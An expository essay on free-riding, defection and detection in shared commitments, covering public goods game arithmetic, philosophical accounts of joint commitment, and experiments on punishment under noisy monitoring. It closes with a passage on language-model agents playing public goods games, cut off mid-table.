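# Free-riding and defection in shared commitments, and how they are detected

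## Free-riding, defection and detection: the basic ideas

Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions to a common effort while giving less than one's share. Defection means failing to do what one committed to do while the commitment still stands. Both are problems for any arrangement in which several parties each promise to do a part, such as a treaty limiting a weapon or a chemical, a pledge among AI companies to test their models, or an agreement among farmers to maintain a shared drain. Contributions can take the form of money, effort, restraint (not building something) or openness (letting others inspect). Each party's return depends on what the others do, often out of sight, so it matters a great deal whether anyone finds out that a party has stopped contributing, and how soon.

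David Hume observed in his *Treatise* of 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly manage it, since each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the others. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the passage and lists three conditions that encourage free-riding. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member would probably lose more by contributing than they would gain from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others give. A member can then reason that if the others produce the good, they will benefit without contributing, and if the others don't, one more contribution won't produce it, so not contributing is better either way. When many members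 reason like this, all of them can end up worse off than if all had contributed.

### Four ways of giving up a share

Suppose four towns around a lake each agree to run a sewage plant. Clean water benefits everyone on the lake, and nobody can stop a town from enjoying it. A fifth town that never signed and keeps piping its waste into the lake free-rides without defecting, because it promised nothing. A town that signed but leaves its plant idle while the others run theirs both defects and free-rides. If all four plants stand idle, all four towns defect but none of them free-rides, since there is no clean water to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this last outcome, where the good never appears, as the strongest form of the free-rider problem.

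A town that signed the agreement can stop doing its share in several ways, which look very different to the towns across the lake. The simplest is silent non-delivery, in which the town switches off the plant but keeps filing reports as if it were running. The other towns then learn of the breach only if they discover it themselves.

Late delivery may be honest, but it can also hide defection. Suppose a town has agreed with its neighbours to build a plant. It postpones the opening from spring to autumn, then to the year after, giving a reason each time and never refusing to build. If the plant opens three years late, the town has saved three years of running costs at its neighbours' expense, even if the delays were honest. For a good while, the neighbours can't tell a town that never means to build from one that is behind schedule.

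Dilution means rewriting or reinterpreting a commitment so that the party owes less under the same name. For example, the town council could decide that sewage counts as "treated" once it has passed through a coarse screen. The town can then truthfully say, in its reports and to any inspector who asks, that it treats its sewage. Only someone who compares the new wording with the old will notice that the town now owes less.

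A party can also withdraw openly with notice, which means telling the other parties that it is stopping, either before or when it stops contributing. Whether this is also a defection depends on the terms of the agreement. If the agreement lets a town leave on a year's notice, a town that writes to the others and runs its plant through the year has not broken the agreement, though it will free-ride afterwards for as long as the others keep the lake clean. If the agreement has no exit clause, a town that leaves is defecting openly. The neighbours lose the town's share in both cases, but they know what they have lost and from what date.

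### The public goods game

Economists study the incentive to free-ride with a simple model, the linear public goods game. Four players hold 20 tokens each. A player who keeps a token gets 1 from it. If the player puts it into the common pool instead, all four players get 0.4 each, for a group total of 1.6.

| Players contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
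|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pool holds 80 and each player receives 80 × 0.4 = 32. A lone free-rider keeps 20 and receives 60 × 0.4 = 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while each of the three contributors gets 24. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.

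A player gets 12 more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do: 44 instead of 32 when the other three contribute, and 20 instead of 8 when none of them does. Yet all four prefer the 32 each gets when everyone contributes to the 20 each gets when nobody does. This is a prisoner's dilemma with several players, in which each does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. In some other free-rider problems, the incentive to hold back depends on how many others are already contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who might avoid paying for a police force that millions of others fund, but would join a local patrol if there were no police.

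Real players also care about more than tokens. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, and in repeated experiments contributions tend to decline. Part of the reason may be what the same entry calls the sucker effect, a dislike of being taken advantage of by free-riders, which can stop people contributing even when contributing would leave them better off. In the table, three contributors who see the fourth hold back still get 24 each, more than the 20 they would get if they all quit, but resentment may make them quit anyway. Or they may hedge, protecting only themselves in a way that weakens the common effort. For example, a lakeside town that distrusts its neighbours might buy a filter for its own drinking water with money it would otherwise have spent on the plant.

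### How long a breach can stay hidden

In a single round, nothing restrains a free-rider. When the game is repeated with no fixed last round, players who free-ride may lose the others' contributions later, and this risk restrains them. The strength of the restraint depends on the detection lag, which is the time between a breach and the other parties learning of it.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It reflects the player's patience and also the chance that the game continues at all. Suppose the others contribute everything until they detect a breach, detect it after exactly k rounds, and never contribute again. A player who always contributes earns 32 in every round, and the discounted sum is

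32 + 32δ + 32δ² + … = 32 / (1 − δ).

A player who free-rides from the start earns 44 for k rounds and 20 in every round after that, which comes to

[44(1 − δ^k) + 20δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Contributing pays at least as well when 32 ≥ 44 − 24δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 0.5.

The 0.5 threshold is the free-rider's gain in each hidden round, 12, divided by the drop of 24 in its payoff on discovery, from 44 to 20. With δ = 0.9, players keep contributing if the detection lag is six rounds (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), but they do better by free-riding if it is seven (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). The longest lag at which players keep contributing is three rounds for less patient players with δ = 0.8, and thirteen for players with δ = 0.95. Below δ = 0.5, players do better by free-riding even if they are discovered after a single round.

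Detection may also depend on chance. If the others have the same chance q of catching a continuing free-rider in each round, contributing is at least as good as free-riding when q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, this threshold is only about 11% per round.

This result depends on several assumptions. The game has no known final round. If it did, nobody would have a reason to contribute in that round, or therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. The other players never raise a false alarm, and they respond the same way to any shortfall, however small, so a free-rider may as well keep all 20 tokens. They also cannot infer the breach from their own returns. In the basic game they could, because a contributor who receives 24 instead of 32 knows at once that 20 tokens are missing. A lag in detection makes sense only where returns arrive late or vary for other reasons, as the state of a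 lake does.

The weakest assumption is that the group will carry out its punishment. Once the three contributors discover the free-rider, they get 20 each if they stop contributing and 24 each if they carry on without the fourth. If they carry on, the threat to stop was empty and the free-rider keeps getting 44. Cooperation among the three is also more fragile. If one of them defects, that person's payoff rises from 24 to 36 while the defection is hidden and falls to 20 on discovery, so the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 12/16 = 0.75. At δ = 0.9, the trio can survive a detection lag of at most two rounds, compared with six for the full group. A group that tolerates one known free-rider therefore has to watch everybody else much more closely.

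### Why notice matters

In this game, if the others stop as soon as a party announces that it is quitting, notice cuts the lag to zero, and the quitter goes straight from 32 to 20 without ever collecting the 44. A party that wants to exploit the others therefore has good reason to keep quiet, and the parties most likely to give notice are those leaving for some other reason. Philosophers and computer scientists have both studied whether a party owes notice anyway, though their approaches are rather different.

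Margaret Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, describes two people, Queenie and Rom, walking to the shops together. Halfway there, Queenie stops and announces that she is going no further. Rom will think that she can't just decide that, because they are on their way to the shops together. Gilbert draws two requirements from the case. First, unless the parties have a special understanding, none can change the shared intention, or release herself from it, without the concurrence of the others. Second, each owes the others the actions that fit the intention, so Rom has the standing to demand that Queenie walk on and to rebuke her if she won't. He has this standing even when a rebuke would be unjustified, as it usually would be if it would make Queenie gravely ill.

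Gilbert grounds all this in a joint commitment, which the parties make together and none may end alone without answering to the others. It forms when each party openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the rest, and all of them know that this has happened. A personal decision, by contrast, can be cancelled at will by the person who made it. Gilbert does allow exits that the parties agree on in advance. If Rom had agreed at the outset that Queenie could stop whenever she liked, he would have had no complaint. A withdrawal clause in a treaty is an exit of this kind.

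In another of Gilbert's examples, which bears more directly on detection, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned decides to go only halfway and puts off telling Olive. When a passer-by asks how far they are going, Olive answers that they intend to reach the top. Gilbert holds that this is true, because the shared intention survives Ned's private change of mind and would survive even if Olive had secretly made the same decision. If she is right, a joint commitment can remain fully in force when nobody intends to keep it, so its existence is poor evidence of what any party will do.

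Michael Bratman's account of shared intention has weaker requirements. Roughly, two people intend to do something together when each intends that they do it, each means to act on both intentions through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Mutual obligations usually accompany a shared intention but are not part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Shared Agency* explains that Bratman traces these obligations to T. M. Scanlon's moral principle that one should live up to expectations one has intentionally created in others. The obligation can be missing where nobody has created such expectations, as in Bratman's example of two duet singers who each say openly that they reserve the right to change their minds. Gilbert answers that the singers have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations, which leaves her account intact.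 Bratman's later paper *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* proposes that one can grant that the obligations exist, and that they may ground criticism, without treating them as what drives the parties to act.

Many philosophers find Gilbert's ban on unilateral withdrawal too strong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One softer proposal, by Abraham Roth, would let a participant revise the shared intention alone when circumstances change, with the others bound to go along unless they think there has been a mistake. The objection to Gilbert has force, because a party to a long agreement can hardly need everyone's permission to respond to changed circumstances. But it concerns only parties who announce that they are leaving. Gilbert holds that the others must also agree, then or beforehand. For Bratman, whether an announcement is enough depends on what the parties have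 led each other to count on. Leaving silently is hard to defend on either account, at least where the parties have led one another to expect that they will do their part.

Computer scientists became interested in giving notice because they wanted software agents and robots to work in teams. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with the example of a convoy. Driver A leads, and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too, but this doesn't stop either from leaving without warning. A could speed away on realising that he doesn't know where B lives, and B could pull over to enjoy the view once he recognises a street. Because B might do this, A could see him pull over with a breakdown, conclude that he now knows the way, and drive on.

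Their remedy is a definition. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal when three things hold:

- They mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved.
- They mutually believe that both want it achieved.
- Until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for it has gone, they go on mutually believing that each holds it at least as a "weak goal".

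An agent with a weak goal either still wants the result, believes it has been achieved and wants both agents to know, or believes it is impossible and wants both to know that. In the second and third cases, the agent has a duty to tell its partner. Levesque and colleagues prove that when one agent privately concludes that the goal is impossible, it drops its commitment to the goal and becomes committed to making the impossibility mutually believed, until it succeeds. They rejected a simpler rule, under which the commitment lapses once the parties are no longer sure of one another, because any moment of doubt would then dissolve any agreement. An agent should keep working even if it suspects that its partner has given up, since it can count on the partner to tell it.

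The theorem covers only an agent that finds the goal achieved or impossible, not one that has merely changed its mind. It also assumes that the agents can always get the message through. Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* describes a later version by Cohen and Levesque that adds the agent whose motive for the goal has lapsed. This comes closer to the ordinary case of a party that no longer thinks the effort worthwhile.

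In 1993, Jennings distinguished commitments, which are pledges to act, from conventions, which are rules for when to reconsider a pledge and what to do then. An agent acting alone may adopt any convention or none, but a team with a joint commitment needs at least a minimum one. Under it, a member must inform all the others if its commitment to the shared objective changes, or if it still wants the objective but no longer wants to pursue it with this team. When members learn that another's commitment has changed, they must work out whether the joint effort is still viable. For Jennings, this minimum convention is the only thing that separates a real team from individuals whose plans happen to be linked.

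Jennings also describes the harm done when an agent drops a commitment without telling the others. If the goal needs every agent's part, the others carry on with tasks that no longer serve any purpose. If the parts merely help each other, an agent may have waited for information that never comes, or chosen a worse route for itself for the sake of a joint gain that is now lost. Still, Jennings doesn't want agents to report every minor change, because constant messages overload the channel and distract the recipients. Under one of his sample conventions, an agent that abandons an unattainable goal always informs the agents that strictly depend on it and, when there is capacity to spare, also informs those that would only have benefited from it.

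All these rules presuppose agents that follow them. A designer can ensure this in a team of robots, but not in a neighbouring town or a rival state. Levesque and colleagues concede that their account offers no way to avoid deception or to recognise true commitment. They add that treaties mostly rest on verifiability, meaning ways to calm suspicions as they arise, and that suspicion at any level rules out a joint commitment in their sense. Hardly any treaty between adversaries would meet that standard, so it is probably too strict as a definition. But they are surely right that a party cannot rely on notice alone when the other side gains by withholding it.

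### Detection rates, false alarms and deterrence

Parties to a shared commitment can check on one another, but a check can miss a real breach or raise a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of real breaches that a check catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a breach in which it signals one anyway. When an alarm sounds, the parties most want to know how likely it is that somebody has broken the agreement. To work that out, they need the prior chance of a breach as well as both rates.

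Suppose the prior chance of a breach is 5%, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Out of 1,000 checks, 50 concern a real breach, and 40 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 concern a party that has kept its word, and 95 of those set it off too. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are genuine, so most of the accused are innocent even though the check seems fairly accurate.

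When breaches are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than improving detection, because most of the cases checked are innocent. Perfect detection, with false alarms still at 10%, would raise the chance that an alarm reflects a real breach only to about 34%. Cutting false alarms to 1%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to about 81%. Adding a second check also helps. If both checks have 80% detection and 10% false alarms, and both go off, the chance of a breach rises to about 77%, provided that they err independently. A second reading from the same faulty instrument would add little.

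But a second check takes time, and the lag condition limits how long detection can take. The players in the repeated game stopped cooperating for good at the first sign of a breach. With a 10% false-alarm rate in each round, they would end an honest arrangement after ten rounds on average. If they wait for confirmation instead, each round of waiting adds one to k, which can be at most six when δ = 0.9.

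Knowing that a breach has occurred is also different from knowing who committed it. Showing which party is responsible is called attribution. A gauge at the lake's outlet may show that somebody is dumping sewage, but not which of four towns is doing it. In the public goods game, a contributor who receives 24 knows that 20 tokens are missing, but not which of the other three players withheld them. Fines and expulsions require attribution, but the punishment in the repeated game, stopping all contributions, does not, so it falls on the innocent as well.

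If a party weighs only its own gain, a penalty deters it when the penalty times the probability of detection exceeds the gain from the breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Thomas Hobbes the general point that penalties work when they are heavy and likely enough that free-riding is no longer worth the risk. One round of free-riding gains 12, so the penalty must exceed 15 if the chance of detection is 80%. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed 120, which is more than all four players hold together. False alarms also raise the required penalty, because a party that faces punishment either way has less reason to behave. If detection is 80% likely but honest parties are penalized 10% of the time, a breach raises the chance of punishment by only 70 percentage points, and the penalty must exceed about 17. Poor attribution has a similar effect, since penalizing the wrong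 town deters nobody.

Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the penalty, and inspectors can do it by checking random sites rather than watching everything. This still costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group that pays for monitoring and punishment produces its common good less efficiently than one whose members contribute voluntarily, so enforcement replaces one free-rider problem with a milder one. Monitoring is itself a common effort, so each of the four towns would prefer the other three to pay for the gauge.

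## Public goods experiments with people

People who play the public goods game for money tend to contribute at first and then stop, whereas pure self-interest would lead them to free-ride from the start. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of twelve such experiments in which players began by giving 40 to 60% of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the rest gave close to nothing.

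In 1988, James Andreoni cast doubt on the idea that contributions fall because players need a few rounds to learn that free-riding pays. Contributions recovered when he restarted the game, although players who had simply learned to free-ride would have had no reason to begin giving again.

### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tried to distinguish between two other explanations. Players may become more pessimistic about one another over the rounds, or they may judge one another fairly accurately but want to give somewhat less than the others do. Fischbacher and Gächter measured what people want and what they expect in two experiments with the same 140 Zurich undergraduates, using the four-player game from the previous section.

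In one experiment, each participant filled in a table stating how many tokens they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to their table, while the other three gave amounts they had fixed beforehand. Since any table might count for real money, participants had good reason to fill it in truthfully. In the other experiment, the same participants played ten ordinary rounds in groups that changed at random each time. In each round, they also guessed the others' average contribution and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Half the sessions ran the experiments in reverse order, and the tables were similar.

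Of the participants, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% wrote zero in every row. Another 12% raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no pattern. The average table followed the line

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution,

so if the others gave 10, the average participant wanted to give about 5.

In each round, a participant's belief about what the others would give was roughly 57% of their previous belief plus 42% of what they had just seen the others give. These weights add up to almost exactly 1, so beliefs fell only if contributions fell first. Even if the small shortfall from 1 is real, it would lower contributions by at most 14% over nine rounds.

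Simulations also supported this explanation. When simulated players updated their beliefs as the real participants did, but contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed near their initial level of 8 tokens. When Fischbacher and Gächter gave the simulated players the participants' actual preferences instead, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. They conclude that cooperation declines because most people only partly match others' contributions, and that free-riders only speed up the decline.

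To see the mechanism, suppose three conditional cooperators play in a group with one free-rider. The cooperators expect the others to give 12 tokens on average in the first round, and they always give three quarters of the amount they expect. After each round, their new expectation is 60% of the old one plus 40% of what the others actually gave.

In round 1 they give 9 each. Each of them sees the other three give 9, 9 and 0, an average of 6, and now expects 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6. In round 2 they give 7.2, see an average of 4.8, and expect 7.68. In round 3 they give 5.76. Their contributions shrink by a fifth every round, as shown in the first row of the table, where the average includes the free-rider.

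| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three partial matchers, one free-rider | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Four partial matchers | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Three full matchers, one free-rider | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Four full matchers | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Partial matching is enough to bring a group's contributions down, even without free-riders. In a group that stays together, one free-rider is also enough, even if the other three members match in full. By round 10 of the first run, the conditional cooperators give only 1.2 tokens each, and someone who saw only that round could hardly tell them from the free-rider. Low contributions late in an arrangement are therefore poor evidence of who meant to exploit it.

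Fischbacher and Gächter's claim that differences between people matter surprisingly little needs some care. They base it on simulations in which every player followed the average table and contributions declined in much the same way until the last few rounds. But the free-riders' zeros help to lower the contributions in that table. Their main conclusion still holds, because even if the whole slope of 0.425 came from the 77% who weren't free-riders, their average slope would be only about 0.55, well short of the 1 that full matching requires.

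### Silent exits and private protection

The way people update their beliefs also suggests how much notice is worth. Suppose two partners each give 10 tokens a round, and one stops without notice. If the other gives whatever they expect to receive, and updates with the same 60/40 weights, they give 10 in the round of the exit, then 6, then 3.6, and so on, 25 in total. With notice before the round, they could have stopped at once and kept all 25. The estimate is rough because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the weights in changing groups whose members saw only a total. Someone who sees a single partner stop completely may well react faster.

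Players in these experiments could protect themselves only by keeping their tokens. Outside the laboratory, people often have a private substitute for the common effort, which makes hedging more attractive. Suppose four towns each lose 20 if their lake stays dirty. A joint plant costs each town 8 but works only if all four pay, while a filter that protects one town costs it 14. If a town thinks that each neighbour will pay with probability r, independently of the others, joining costs it 8 + 20(1 − r³) on average. Joining is cheaper than the filter only if r is above about 89%.

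A modest doubt about each neighbour is therefore enough to make a town buy the filter, even though all four towns would be better off with the plant. If the filter's price falls to 10, the town needs to be about 97% sure that each neighbour will pay for the plant. Once the other towns know that one has bought a filter, they have no reason to pay for the plant.

### Punishing free-riders

Fehr and Gächter let players punish individual free-riders instead of cutting their own contributions. Their 112 participants, students at the University of Zurich, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a new group each round.

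In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign each one up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. Assigning one point to a member cost the punisher 1 token, two points cost 2 tokens, and ten cost 30. The order of the contributions on the screen changed every round, so nobody could recognise an earlier offender or build a reputation.

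Three punishment points cut a lone free-rider's earnings from 44 to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing, so the three contributors can make free-riding unprofitable by paying 1 token each. But each would prefer that the other two pay, and a purely selfish player would never do so, especially in a group that is about to break up. Standard theory therefore predicts no punishment and no contributions in any round.

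The participants' average contributions, out of 20, were very different:

| Group and rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it was removed, so the threat itself mattered. Players gave the heaviest punishments to those whose contributions were furthest below the others' average. In the groups that stayed together, 89% of punished players who had given less than the maximum gave more in the next round, and the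 average increase across all these cases was 4.6 tokens.

In the early rounds, the groups earned less with punishment than without it, because members paid to impose fines and also lost the money they were fined. The stable groups earned more with punishment from round 4 onward, and about 20% more by the final round. The changing groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds.

In this comparison, players gained the power to punish at the same time as they began to see what each member contributed. In the rounds without punishment, they had learned only their group's total, so some of the rise could have come from being seen. A later experiment makes this unlikely to be the main cause. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), some groups saw every member's true choice whether or not they could punish. Average contributions were 5.6 out of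 20 when players could respond to free-riders only by holding back too, and 12.4 when they could also punish.

### When the reports are unreliable

In both experiments so far, punishers knew exactly what each member had contributed. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, made that information unreliable. In Bonn, 192 people, mostly undergraduates, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the usual payoffs. After each round, every player received a report of each other member's contribution. Depending on the group, reports were accurate always, 90% of the time or half the time, and the players knew these odds. Inaccurate reports showed a random wrong number. Whether a report was accurate was drawn separately for each one, so two players could see different figures for the same person.

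In most of the groups, players could spend up to 10 extra tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Players punished more when they might be punishing the innocent. Grechenig and colleagues had expected them to hold back, in line with the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

| Accuracy of reports | Punished, share of opportunities | Average contribution with punishment | Average contribution without punishment |
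|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 16.4 | – |
| 50% | 25.2% | 11.3 | 8.8 |

An opportunity is one player's chance to punish one other player in one round. The figure of 9.2 comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. As reports became less accurate, players punished more often but somewhat more mildly each time, and total punishment rose. Only the differences between the fully accurate and the half-accurate reports were statistically reliable.

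Average earnings fell from 36.7 tokens a round with accurate reports to 31.2 with half-accurate ones. Without punishment, an average contribution of 8.8 gives earnings of about 35.3 under the payoff rule, including the same 10 extra tokens. Groups with half-accurate reports would therefore have earned more if nobody had been able to punish. Even at 90% accuracy, where contributions stayed high, the cost of punishment reduced earnings to roughly the level of groups that could not punish.

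Reports with only 10% errors do so much damage because a group of four receives twelve of them every round. If everyone gives all 20 tokens, any wrong report shows a shortfall, so the chance that at least one member sees apparent evidence of free-riding in a given round is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

People punished by mistake also reacted badly. For each punishment point they received, players who had given less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. Grechenig and colleagues found no sign that these cuts were smaller when reports were unreliable. People who had done their share apparently resented punishment just as much when they knew it might be an honest mistake.

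Ambrus and Greiner studied a simpler kind of error in a much longer game. Their 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three. Each round, a player gave either all 20 tokens or none, and each contribution paid every member 10. In the noisy groups, all three members saw a record in which a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as "no contribution", but a failure to contribute was always recorded correctly. Each point of regular punishment cost the punisher 1 and the target 3, while strong punishment took 6 from the target and could push the target's earnings for the round below zero.

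| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Net earnings, accurate record | Net earnings, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

When the record was accurate, earnings were higher when punishment was stronger. When the record was noisy, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left players with lower earnings than they had without punishment. Strong punishment returned earnings to about the no-punishment level. The evidence that regular punishment lowered earnings is not overwhelming, because the drop was significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages (p = 0.319).

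The extra rounds didn't solve the problem. Players in the noisy groups kept punishing throughout the game, whereas groups with an accurate record and strong punishment hardly needed to punish after the first few rounds. This makes sense, since even in an honest group of three, there is a 27% chance each round that the record wrongly shows at least one member defecting.

"No contribution" records also become less reliable as free-riding gets rarer. With regular punishment, players in the noisy groups contributed 48% of the time, so about 92% of these records were true. With strong punishment, they contributed 80% of the time, and about 71% of the records were true. If they had contributed 95% of the time, only about a third would have been true. A group that keeps punishing every such record as harshly as it did at the start will therefore punish mostly innocent members once nearly everyone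 contributes.

One remedy is to take the decision to punish away from individuals. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) had groups vote on whether to punish a member. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not members could see contributions accurately, mainly because it curbed the punishment of contributors. The case for a single central punisher looks weaker, because *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) found that centralising punishment did not increase cooperation, even though cooperators were punished less often than under individual punishment. Avoiding unjust punishment seems to help, but it isn't always enough to make people contribute.

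### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Parties that see only a combined result can't tell who defected, and they have to decide how to respond to a bad result that may be bad luck. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls if a firm cheats, but also if demand is weak.

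In their model, the firms keep to the agreement as long as the price stays above a set trigger. When it falls below the trigger, for a fixed number of periods they all compete as if they had no agreement, and then they go back to limiting output. If the trigger and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm gains by cheating, so none does. Every price war then follows weak demand, and every firm can work out that nobody cheated. They still have to carry out the price war, because firms would cheat if they expected to be forgiven.

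The same reasoning applies to the public goods game. Suppose an alarm that all four players can see may go off after each round. It goes off with probability f if everyone contributed, and with probability d if one player kept their tokens. After an alarm, nobody contributes for T rounds, and then cooperation resumes. As before, δ is the weight a player gives to the next round.

Let W be the advantage, in discounted tokens, of being in a cooperating group over being in one that never contributes again. Cooperation brings 12 extra tokens a round (32 instead of 20), and an alarm costs a player (1 − δ^T)W, because it delays the advantage by T rounds. So

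W = 12 + δW − δf(1 − δ^T)W.

A player who free-rides for one round gains 12 but raises the chance of an alarm from f to d. Contributing is at least as good if

12 ≤ δ(d − f)(1 − δ^T)W.

Replacing the 12 with its value from the first equation and dividing by W gives

1 − δ ≤ δ(d − 2f)(1 − δ^T).

With δ = 0.9, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, two rounds of punishment are enough. An honest group then cooperates for ten rounds on average before a false alarm triggers two rounds of punishment, so its members earn an average of 30 a round instead of 32. This loss is small compared with the loss from ending cooperation for good after the first false alarm.

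False alarms affect the condition in two ways, by making punishment less informative and by reducing the value of the cooperation that a cheat would lose. If the false alarm rate reaches 35%, no punishment deters cheating, however long it lasts, even though the alarm still goes off more than twice as often when somebody cheats.

Players need to agree on such a rule in advance, and real groups don't seem to find one by themselves. In Ambrus and Greiner's noisy groups without punishment, contributions fell over the game, and groups that started with some contributions tended to end with none. These players had never agreed on when a punishment should end. They also knew which round was the last, and in theory that alone stops selfish players from cooperating.

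### Students and small stakes

The participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned about $32 for two hours, and those in Bonn earned less than 14 euros for one hour. A government deciding whether to keep to a treaty has far more at stake, and officials may spend months discussing the decision. It is therefore unclear how far the results apply to governments or firms.

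Public goods experiments test the theory that people usually apply to firms and states. If parties care only about their own payoff, they should give nothing in these games, whether a token is worth a cent or a million dollars. Students often give half their tokens and pay to punish strangers, which shows that this assumption can fail, but not that a firm's board would behave the same way. The arithmetic of false alarms applies more easily to firms and states, since a 10% error rate produces just as many unfounded accusations when the stakes are high.

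Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a field experiment by Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier among the studies suggesting that many people cooperate if others do. On punishment, Fehr and Gächter quote Hywel Francis's account of the 1984 British miners' strike. Mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate supporters of what they called the "scab union", and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. They punished neighbours they would go on living among, even though doing so left them somewhat worse off themselves. Ambrus and Greiner also point to research on defective tyres made during labour strife at Bridgestone/Firestone, and on the quality of construction equipment produced during labour unrest.

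The evidence so far concerns individuals and workforces, but Grechenig and colleagues draw a comparison with international law, where states often struggle to find out what others are doing and sanctions hurt the state that imposes them as well as its target. They note that international law limits such sanctions and that many treaties require the parties to share information, which their results would support. The parallel is suggestive but doesn't test their findings, since these rules also have other historical causes.

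The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to states or firms. Even among people, the benefit of punishment varies between societies, as Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 when they ran the game in several cultures. The willingness to punish at one's own expense is probably the result least certain to apply to states and firms. Anger at a free-rider may be enough to make a student spend a few tokens, but a ministry that wants to impose sanctions has to justify the cost to people who may not be angry.

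## AI agents and federated learning

AI systems can also free-ride on a common effort. Researchers study this mainly in federated learning and in games between language models. The games test whether the models free-ride at all. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together, and they may need to find out which of them has stopped doing its share.

### Language models in the public goods game

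Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained to produce text. To have one play a game, researchers give it the rules and the results so far each round and ask for a decision. A model that acts this way is called an agent. Some models, called reasoning models, work through a problem at length before they answer.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation. They adapted a 2006 experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, then put up to 20 tokens into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally.

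Every agent received 20 extra tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these to reward or fine one another, and each token spent either gave the recipient 1 token or took away 3. Agents saw what the others had contributed, but their labels changed every round and they couldn't communicate. The prompts included the rules but no goal.

With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, compared with 0.4 in the four-player game. If nobody pays for fines, each agent gets 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

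| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conventional* | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
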